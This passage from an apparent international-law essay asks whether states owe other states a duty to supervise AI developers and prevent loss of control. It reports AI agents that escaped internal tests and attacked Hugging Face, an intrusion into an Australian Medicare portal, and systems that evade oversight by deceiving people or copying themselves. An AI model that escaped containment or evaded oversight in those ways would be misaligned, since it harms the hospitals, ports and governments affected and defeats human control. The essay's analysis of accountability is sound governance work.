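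For loss of control, the right to demand an end to the breach is probably the most valuable. If the duty to prevent harm requires states to regulate how developers contain dangerous systems, a state with no such rules is in breach for as long as it does nothing, even if no system escapes. Another state could demand that it start supervising its developers, which would be more useful than a right to compensation after a catastrophe.

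Assurances are harder to obtain, because the Court has usually presumed that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has declared unlawful. EJIL: Talk! notes that this presumption is missing from the 2026 judgment. The Court instead considered the nature of the duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and noted that Myanmar still denied causing any harm. The Court would probably be more willing to trust a government that admitted its mistakes after an AI accident.

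When the Commission adopted Article 48 in 2001, it acknowledged that the right to claim reparation for others went somewhat beyond existing law. The 2026 judgment gives that right stronger legal support. The Commission left open whether a state that is not injured may also take countermeasures. The sanctions that many countries imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine are evidence that it may, but governments have not agreed on a rule. A distant country that wanted to suspend its treaty obligations towards State A would therefore take a greater legal risk than State B would.

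### What the climate opinion added

Since July 2025, such claims can also rest on customary law. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) held that states owe their customary duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases to all states, "in particular" the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. Every state has a common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, so any state may complain about another's failure to take proper care without showing damage of its own.

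State B would rely on this same duty, but State A does not necessarily owe it to every state when the danger comes from software. The Court limited its conclusion to greenhouse gases and based it on "global common goods" such as the atmosphere, which, unlike a hospital's computers, no state owns. The internet connects every country, but its cables and servers are on some state's territory. If an escaped system damages a hospital and a port in State B, the dispute is probably between State A and State B alone, and State C has no claim merely because it dislikes how State A regulates AI.

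The argument for a duty owed to all states is stronger when the danger is permanent loss of control. Such a duty need not concern a shared resource, as the ban on genocide shows. In *Barcelona Traction*, the Court relied on the importance of the rights at stake, and human extinction would destroy every right it listed. A state could reasonably argue that if the international community has a legal interest in the survival of a single people, it has one in the survival of all peoples. No court has yet considered this argument. A court might hesitate because genocide is deliberate, whereas a government that supervises AI badly may only have been careless. But the Court has now held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all, and carelessness is enough to breach that duty.

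### Common concern of humankind

The idea of common concern grew out of a 1988 proposal by Malta that the UN General Assembly declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind, a status the deep seabed already had. Other governments were wary of the implications, and in Resolution 43/53 the Assembly instead recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind", because climate is essential to life on earth.

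The two main environmental treaties of 1992 adopted the phrase in their preambles. The parties to the climate convention acknowledge that change in the earth's climate is a common concern of humankind. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity say the same about conserving biodiversity, then immediately reaffirm that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. Brazil, for example, keeps its rights over its forests, but other countries may properly ask what is happening to the species in them.

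Lawyers disagree about whether the phrase "common concern of humankind" has any further legal effect. On a modest view, a state cannot dismiss questions about a common concern as interference in its internal affairs, but it has no new duties. The treaties support this view because they use the phrase in their preambles, which help to interpret a treaty but do not normally create obligations. In 2015, the International Law Commission replaced the phrase with a weaker expression in its draft guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, partly because the legal consequences were unclear. The Commission restored the phrase in 2021.

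Thomas Cottier, a Swiss professor of international economic law, has tried to turn common concern into a full legal principle for problems that no state can solve alone and that might eventually threaten international peace and stability. In *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law*, which he edited in 2021, he argues that states should have a duty to cooperate on these problems and a duty to act at home without waiting for a global agreement. He also argues that they should help secure compliance by other states, through trade measures if necessary.

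Loss of control over AI fits the description of a common concern fairly well. A duty to cooperate might require State A to negotiate about common testing standards and share information about escapes. A duty to act at home would prevent it from delaying all regulation until its competitors had regulated too. If State A did nothing, other states might restrict its developers' access to their markets, within the limits of trade law.

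However, Cottier's principle is mostly a proposal for how the law should develop. Governments have accepted the phrase "common concern" partly because it committed them to little, so they probably have not also accepted a duty to punish each other. The climate opinion supports a more limited role for the phrase. The Court cited it when concluding that parties to the climate treaties owe their obligations to one another as a group. The phrase helped to establish who may complain, but the obligations came from other parts of the treaties.

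No treaty gives AI safety this status, and writers on AI often make the factual argument for it without the legal one. Llerena (2024) argues that artificial general intelligence poses existential risks to humanity and that reducing them requires global cooperation. At a meeting in Venice the same year, a group of AI scientists called for AI safety to be recognized as a "global public good". In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines for the technology, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* does argue for a legal duty to cooperate on AI, but derives it from the precautionary principle. These are good reasons for states to declare AI safety a common concern, but scientists and UN officials cannot do so for them.

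### Why common heritage fits AI less well

Common heritage concerns who controls and benefits from a place or a resource. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state or company may claim the deep seabed. An international authority manages mining there on behalf of humankind, and states are supposed to share the benefits fairly. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same idea to the Moon, but few states have joined it, and none of the leading space powers has.

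A country with no large AI companies might favor treating advanced AI as common heritage, because it could then claim a share of the profits or access to the models. But the seabed had no owner when states agreed to manage it together, whereas AI models already belong to companies and run on computers inside particular countries, so those companies and their governments would have to give up something valuable.

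Common ownership would not by itself make the technology safer, because an international authority could lose control of a system just as a company could. Common concern requires less of State A, since the developer keeps its property and the government keeps its authority over the developer. Other states gain only an interest in how State A uses that authority, which is what they need if they mainly worry about an escape.

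### Where the duty comes from

Neither idea specifies what State A must do. The Gambia won because the Genocide Convention already banned what Myanmar had done, and a state can use Article 48 only if it can point to a breach. If no rule required State A to supervise AI developers, giving every government the right to complain would achieve nothing. Anyone who argues that existing law covers loss of control because it threatens all of humanity therefore still has to identify an obligation that State A owes.

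The duty to prevent significant harm can fill this gap. It is uncertain whether the duty covers software as well as pollution, but that uncertainty affects State B's claim as much as anyone else's.

The duty to protect life under human rights treaties is another candidate. In 2004 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that every party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a legal interest in every other party's compliance. If State A fails to protect its own residents from a foreseeable catastrophe, another party could object without having to prove that State A owes anything to people abroad.

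Obligations owed to all states are useful even when a danger threatens every state. If an AI system could destroy every country, then every other country is a potential victim, and in principle State A already owes each of them a duty of care. But a government that relies only on the duty owed to it individually may have to show a real risk to its own territory, which is difficult when nobody knows where an escaped system would go. If State A owes the duty to all states, the complaining state only has to show that the risk exists somewhere.

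A wider right to complain also helps when the injured state prefers not to. Australia dealt with OpenAI after the Medicare intrusion and made no known claim against the United States, its most important ally. A smaller country that depends on State A for trade, weapons or the AI models themselves might not risk a dispute, so State A might escape scrutiny if only injured states could object. But if any state could complain, a rival could use a safety claim to slow down State A's AI industry while neglecting safety at home. A court can reject a claim that lacks evidence, but it would not normally reject a well-founded one because the claimant had selfish motives.

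### Consent to a court's jurisdiction

Even when a state has the right to complain about a breach, the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states consent, however important the duty. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal argued that Australia had violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination by making an agreement with Indonesia about oil and gas off their coast. The Court agreed that states owe respect for that right to everyone, but held that this and consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". It could not rule against Australia without first judging the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented.

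*ICJ*, by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar (IIMM), explains that The Gambia could sue because of Article 9 of the Genocide Convention. Under that article, the parties accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty unless they opt out when they join. Bangladesh had opted out, so it would have needed Myanmar's agreement to bring the case itself. The United States and China have also opted out, so a state could not use The Gambia's route against either of them, even for genocide. No treaty offers a comparable route for AI.

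States can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over nearly all disputes with other states that have done the same. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s because of the *Nicaragua* case, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, accepts but excludes disputes with past and present members of the Commonwealth, such as Australia. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recognises that it may be hard to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction to apply the precautionary principle to AI, so it turns to human rights bodies.

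Court proceedings can also be slow. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, the Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued. The final judgment took seven years, and Myanmar has two more years to report on the restitution it has made. Moffett (2026) warns in *Repairing a Genocide* that turning the judgment into help for survivors will be a separate struggle. An early order to suspend a dangerous AI test might still arrive in time, but only if someone outside the company knew about the test.

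A government can invoke another state's responsibility without going to court. It can name the duty in a formal diplomatic note and demand that State A comply. The note could also later serve as evidence of what states believe the law requires.

The General Assembly can also vote to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, without the consent of the states whose conduct is at issue. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion. In May 2026 the Assembly endorsed that opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it (allAfrica, 2026). A similar majority could ask the Court what states must do to keep AI systems on their territory under control. The answer could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers software and whether a state owes that duty to everyone, though it would not bind the host states.

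## What governments have said and done about the risk

Judges deciding whether a state must keep privately built AI systems under control would look at what governments already do about the risk and why. Since 2023 governments have often talked about loss of control, mostly at summits and at the United Nations, but hardly any has suggested that international law obliges it to act. A state bringing a claim against another could still use these statements, mainly to prove that the other state knew about the danger.

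### Why practice alone is not enough

A general practice becomes custom only if states accept it as law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with Germany along a line equally distant from each coast. States had used that method in about fifteen earlier cases, but the International Court of Justice was not persuaded that the method was custom, because nothing showed that those states had felt legally bound to use it.

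The Court added that the practice should include that of the states whose interests are specially affected. For loss of control, these presumably include the few countries where companies build the most advanced systems. If twenty countries without an AI industry banned badly contained tests, their laws would count for less than the laws of twenty countries normally would.

The weight of a UN resolution as evidence of what states accept as law depends on its wording and the vote. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning the weapons' use did not establish a customary ban, because so many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The Assembly's main resolutions on AI met almost no opposition, but they contain no duty to keep AI systems under control.

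According to the International Law Commission, a state's silence can also count as acceptance, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Medicare intrusion was fairly minor, so Australia's apparent silence towards the United States afterwards is weak evidence for or against acceptance.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, which included the United States, China and the United Kingdom, acknowledged that substantial risks may come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

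The declaration contains no binding language. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent. They also state that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they do not promise to enforce it.

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, recognising that severe risks could come from a system that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This is close to the running example. The ministers also planned to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. The companies that made safety commitments at Seoul did so voluntarily.

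After Seoul, the summits moved away from loss of control. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which mentions safety but has no passage on systems that escape human control. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. Both later supported the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which concentrates on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and relies on voluntary initiatives. It also has no passage on loss of control like the one agreed in Seoul.

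A lawyer for State B would therefore cite the two earlier texts. If State A signed at Bletchley, it can't easily argue that nobody in its government had heard of the risk. Under the duty to prevent harm, this helps to show that State A should have known it needed rules for its developers. It doesn't show that State A knew a particular system was about to escape, the way Albania must have known about the mines in its waters. To show that, State B would need something like an incident report that reached a regulator.

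Signing the declaration also doesn't mean accepting a duty. A government can warn that a pandemic would be catastrophic without agreeing that it owes its neighbours compensation if one starts on its territory. Such declarations are sometimes the beginning of new customary law, as supporters of a customary duty might argue. But if a custom were forming, the wording should become firmer over time, and on loss of control it became weaker after 2024.

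### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted the resolution, and the British diplomat Kariuki later praised American leadership on the subject in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It encourages but does not require states to have systems tested and their risks reduced before deployment. A Chinese resolution in July 2024 dealt with helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

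In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of a wider agreement on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and launched the Dialogue a month later. The August resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports are to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

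The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In September it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests and attacked Hugging Face. These reports are not binding, but they could still matter in court, because the climate cases depended on scientific findings that governments had accepted. The panel is a more official source than most AI research, although the United States would point out that it voted against the appointments.

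The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue produced an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The first two areas of agreement they identified were the promise of AI for development and the gap between countries with computing power and skills and those without (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Protecting children also stood out, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

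Such a summary is weak evidence of what states accept as law, since it records two diplomats' impressions of a discussion. The governments' own statements would be better evidence, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that those statements share no basic principles of governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, which the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention. Few delegations suggested where states might prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Access to the technology was the only theme that might produce commitments. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings.

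The Security Council gave loss of control more attention. On 23 September 2026, France chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be kept safe (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither man spoke for a state, so their remarks cannot help create customary international law.

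AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, up from 5 statements four years earlier. Few governments can now claim that they have never considered the subject. The Security Council can impose duties on every state, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, but it imposed none for AI after the September briefing.

### What the United States and China accept

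The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated this in New Delhi. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity as an alternative to restriction (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). At the Council's September 2026 meeting, after the OpenAI incidents, Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

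President Trump took the same position at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it. Reports differ on what else he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says it was "robust regulation", while the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported "globalist" regulation. Anadolu's version would be a rejection of international rules, while Prokerala's would also cover strict domestic rules, which a duty of care would most likely require.

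These statements have less legal effect than their tone suggests. If the old duty to prevent harm already covers software, the American objections came too late to exempt the United States from it. Kratsios and Trump objected to global institutions and regulation, which is different from denying that a state must take care not to harm its neighbours. The statements do show that a new rule specific to AI lacks the support of the most important host state, so it would be very hard to call the practice general.

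China has taken nearly the opposite position in public. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the September Council meeting. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping said he wanted AI to remain under human control. But a government can support a UN process without accepting that it already has a duty towards State B, and it may favour negotiations because it thinks no rule exists yet.

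The most useful practice may be an arrangement between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

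This resembles the duty to notify a neighbour of an emergency and makes it harder for either government to argue that such warnings are impractical. But two states cannot create a general practice alone, and neither government has said anything to suggest that it considers the warnings legally required. The channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it.

### Is due diligence binding in cyberspace?

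An AI agent that escapes over the internet causes harm in much the same way as a hacker, so governments' statements about hacking may matter more than their speeches about AI. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with digital technology. The group presented this as a voluntary norm, and governments have disagreed ever since about whether international law also makes it a binding duty.

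France, Estonia, the Netherlands, Finland, Germany, Japan, Norway and Costa Rica are among the countries that have said the duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations. Japan argued in its 2021 position that this duty gives the victim a claim against the country where the operation started, even if the operation cannot be attributed to a state.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and acceptance needed to make due diligence a general obligation. Israel, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have also denied or doubted that a customary rule of due diligence exists for cyberspace. The United Kingdom argues that states would not have called the norm voluntary if they had thought it was already law. The British and New Zealand positions are narrower than the American one because they concern a rule specific to cyberspace, which leaves more room for the view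 that the older general rule applies there anyway. Australia takes an intermediate position, accepting that sovereignty brings responsibilities but saying only that a state "should" take reasonable steps if it knows of harmful activity on its territory and can stop it.

More governments have spoken in favor of a binding duty than against it, but the main doubters include the United States and the United Kingdom, which host leading developers. If State A were the Netherlands, State B could cite the Dutch government's own position, but if State A were the United States, State B would first have to prove that the rule exists.

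Winning that argument might not be enough either, because the 2015 norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's AI agent does not commit one unless its conduct is attributable to a state. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 avoids this problem because its test is whether an operation affects the victim state's rights and has serious adverse consequences, whoever carries it out. But the majority view in the manual also rejects a general duty to take preventive measures. On that view, State A would have to shut down the servers once it knew that copies of the system were attacking State B, but would not have had to inspect the developer's test environment beforehand. This is a serious limitation if the system can copy itself within minutes.

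The environmental cases require a government to investigate danger in advance. State A would therefore prefer to treat the escape as a cyber incident, while State B would prefer to describe training and testing the system as a hazardous activity. No court has yet had to choose between these classifications.

### Domestic rules as a measure of care

If State A does owe a duty of care, a court has to decide what a careful government would have done. Laws other governments have passed are good evidence of this, and two sets of rules deal with loss of control directly.

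California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One listed cause is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The plan must also cover models that a company uses only internally and that might get around its oversight, which is important because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

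The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. A signatory should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. One of the Act's recitals repeats, almost word for word, the Bletchley summit's phrase about unintended issues of control.

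The California and EU rules both count as state practice, even though California is only a regional government. They are weak evidence of acceptance as law, because neither California nor the EU claimed that international law required these rules. China's nearest equivalent is a framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025. It includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but it is weaker evidence still because it is not binding.

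The laws are more useful as evidence of what is feasible. If California can make developers plan for a model that gets around their oversight, State A will struggle to argue that no government knew what to require. The United States could object that one state's statute does not set a national standard, let alone an international one, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the federal government cannot easily claim that it lacks the means to act. Its action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 took two of them offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

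A court should be careful about making the strictest domestic law the minimum for everyone, because governments might then avoid passing strict laws. The two sets of rules both require a developer to assess the risk of losing control beforehand and to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong, so a court could more safely rely on those shared requirements.

Even these rules would have been of little help to Australia. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the intrusion into the Medicare portal would not have been reportable on that ground. The European deadlines are stricter, but the reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. Neither set of rules requires anyone to warn another country's government that an AI system has entered computers there.

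## The argument that existing law is enough, and the replies

Governments have rarely said that international law obliges them to control privately built AI systems. Some scholars think this matters less than it seems, because rules that predate AI already require states to take care. One can agree with them and still want more rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that, given technology leaders' warnings about AI, international legal efforts to regulate it are urgently needed.

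Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who publish statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. Each statement has more than 100 signatories. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group also plans to address AI.

### From an uncertain catastrophe to a duty to regulate

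The most ambitious argument comes from the Hong Kong law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They begin by noting that experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought it could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their argument rests only on the premise that nobody can rule the danger out, so they do not try to prove these researchers right.

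Their second premise is the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns the environment, but they argue that the principle now applies far more widely. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, WTO rules let governments restrict food provisionally while the evidence is insufficient, and EU courts apply it to public health and consumer safety.

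Next, they argue that the principle requires governments to act, rather than merely permitting them to. They rely partly on the 2011 seabed mining opinion, in which the judges treated ignoring plausible risks as a failure of due diligence. Finally, they turn to the right to life, because human rights bodies already have the power to hear complaints. This right also helps define what the duty requires, since the European Court of Human Rights expects states to license and supervise dangerous activities.

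Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. In response, Druzin and his co-authors cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also point out that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which requires choosing the cheapest way to reduce a risk but not proving that the benefits exceed the costs. This defence works better for containment checks than for a ban on advanced AI, because a ban might also prevent the development of medicines that would have saved lives.

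The argument is about extinction, so it doesn't automatically cover a system that closes some hospitals for a few weeks. The Rio wording, "serious or irreversible damage", would allow the argument to be extended to such a system, but State B itself would have to make the case for extending it.

### From older duties of care to AI

Coco and Dias (2024) rely on fewer premises in *‘Handle with Care’*. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in many rules, so State B need not prove that it is a rule of its own. They identify two general duties that already apply to AI. The *Corfu Channel* duty depends on what a state knew or should have known, whereas the no-harm rule requires care once there is a risk of significant harm.

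State B could rely on the no-harm rule to complain about how State A supervised the test, and on *Corfu Channel* if State A later left copies of the system running on servers it knew about.

In one of Coco and Dias' examples, companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognise. AI is well known to fail outside its training data, so the companies' host state should have known that the rights of people abroad were at risk. Coco and Dias wrote the chapter in 2021, before ChatGPT, and many of their examples involve biased software or people who rely on it too much. An agent breaking out of a test is a different kind of failure, but a government could also learn about that risk from published evidence.

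In 2025 Dias extended the argument to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post presenting work by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. She calls existing international law technology-neutral, so states do not have to amend it for each invention. Another Just Security article calls this "evolutionary interpretation" and cites as an example the law on the use of force, which the International Court of Justice has applied to all weapons.

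However, a technology-neutral rule can still have a limited subject. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to poisons that chemists have not invented yet, but it does not apply to software. Neutrality means that a state cannot escape a duty merely because AI is new, but a state alleging a breach still has to show that the duty covers harm from a loss of control over AI.

Dias herself is cautious about the rule State B needs most. She writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. That qualification matters more than her other concession, that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. The second concession is slightly too broad, since a state is responsible for agents its army deploys, and it does not weaken State B's case, which is about State A's own failure to supervise.

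### What State A would have to do

No treaty lists what the duty of care requires for AI. If the duty does cover software, a court could work out those requirements from the duties that judges have already recognised and from the measures that Coco and Dias recommend.

| Stage | What reasonable care would probably require of State A | What would suggest a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A law that makes developers of the most capable systems assess the risk of losing control, and an authority with the staff to check their assessments | No such law, or an authority that approved every assessment without asking questions |
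| During testing | Independent checks that test environments are closed; rules that make developers monitor their agents, keep logs and report serious alarms; a power to halt tests | No record of inspections, or a decision to let a test resume before anyone had found the cause of an alarm |
| After an escape | Orders to shut the system down and switch off servers in State A; prompt warnings to the states at risk; an investigation that preserves the logs | A long gap between the first report to officials and the warning to State B, or copies still running on servers that officials could have switched off |

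Coco and Dias also suggest safeguards, such as a system that turns itself off after a set time or when a critical safety feature deteriorates. They warn that human oversight is useful only if it reduces the risk, which it may not do because people tend to trust a machine's output. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue, so an inspector who checked only for human supervision would have been satisfied.

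State B might also have a right to information before anything goes wrong. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland feared pollution from a British nuclear fuel plant. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks. The tribunal was applying a treaty on the sea, so its order is only an analogy for AI.

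### Is the precautionary principle binding?

Legal authorities conflict on the precautionary principle, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites both sides. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In 2024 the full tribunal held that states must apply it when they regulate greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. But in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law.

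The argument from extinction works only if the precautionary principle applies outside the environment and imposes a duty, and both points are open to doubt. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, thinks the principle does require action, but that in general international law it applies only to the environment. James Crawford wrote that it can be understood as a justification for regulating. On that reading, it would help a government that wanted to restrict AI but would not force a reluctant one to do so. Treaties that apply precaution to particular chemicals do not prove that states accept it for every dangerous technology.

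An even stronger version of the principle would reverse the burden of proof, requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe. Druzin and his co-authors favour this for AI but accept that it does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*.

State B doesn't need a separate precautionary principle if the duty to prevent harm covers software. Precaution is then part of reasonable care, as it is for seabed mining, so State A could not ignore a credible risk merely because experts disagreed about it. But the principle affects only how much care the duty requires, so it can't be used to extend the duty to software.

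### Harm nobody specifically foresaw

In Just Security, Dias accepts that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm and that an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable. State A could say that nobody expected this system to find this flaw and attack this hospital.

The answer depends on how precisely State A had to foresee the harm. A dam inspector knows that storms happen without knowing which one will test the dam. Coco and Dias apply this reasoning to human rights law and argue that governments already know AI is unpredictable, so they cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that developers who proceed despite a grave risk they cannot predict should bear more responsibility.

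This reasoning can go too far. If knowing that AI is unpredictable were enough, every accident with any AI system would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer rule anything out. Coco and Dias come close to this view when they write that even the slightest chance of malfunction requires the utmost care, although they are referring to dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons and AI-controlled power systems.

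A more workable test would be whether similar systems had already behaved this way, or whether credible evaluations showed that they could. Since July 2026, State A could hardly claim surprise if an agent with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards got out of a test. It would have a much better defence if a program for reading X-rays unexpectedly attacked a port. The duty would still apply in the second case, but State A would probably not have breached it.

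### Damage done through software

Coco and Dias argue that the customary no-harm rule extends beyond the "physical consequences" to which the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on prevention. They quote the Commission's special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to limit the subject to ecological questions. The quotation helps State B less than it appears to, because the same sentence describes ecological questions as one kind of activity "involving the physical uses of territory", which suggests that the subject was physical from the start.

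Their other evidence has a similar weakness. They cite UN surveys that list the cost of relocating people and anxiety about nuclear damage among the losses the rule might cover. These examples show that the harm can be non-physical, but because both result from a physical danger, they don't show that the cause can be non-physical too.

A closer comparison is Article 38 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which is about preventing electrical equipment in one country from disrupting telecommunications in another. But a port's booking system is not obviously a telecommunication installation, and the clause was aimed at interference between equipment. Coco and Dias also mention a 1936 treaty that required governments to stop certain harmful broadcasts from their territory. The treaty shows that states can accept responsibility for private signals that cross a border,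 though a sceptic could say that they signed it because no general rule covered the problem.

State B's position is strongest if patients die, because the Commission counts effects on human health as harm. State B would still have to show that the rule covers running an AI system.

### What counts as reasonable care

No settled standard exists for keeping an advanced AI system under control, so a government may not know how much supervision is enough. Coco and Dias, for example, suggest that states avoid machine-learning systems when nobody can explain how they reach their decisions, and perhaps return to older programs that follow explicit rules. Taken literally, this advice would rule out all of today's leading models. Governments everywhere allow those models, so a court could not treat the advice as customary law.

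Other recommendations are much easier to apply. A court can find out whether an independent body audited a developer, or whether officials had the power to stop a test. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If this is right, judges could often ask whether the government had required the checks and read the results, instead of deciding how safe a system should be.

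Judges already apply vague standards of care to doctors and factory owners. The uncertainty matters most when State A has made a serious effort and experts disagree about whether it did enough. State B would probably lose such a case because it has to prove the breach. It would have a much stronger case against a government that had no rules, or that knew about repeated alarms and did nothing. The vague standard protects governments that make some effort, but they still owe a duty.

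### Proof that better supervision would have helped

State B needs this proof only if it wants compensation, but most of the evidence is probably in State A. The developer has the test logs, and State A's regulator may have the only record of what officials knew.

In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued that whoever carries out a potentially dangerous activity should have to prove it is safe, since they have most of the information. The Court has not adopted this rule, but it has allowed victims to rely on circumstantial evidence. If State A let the developer delete its logs after State B had asked for them, a court might infer that the logs would have supported State B's claim.

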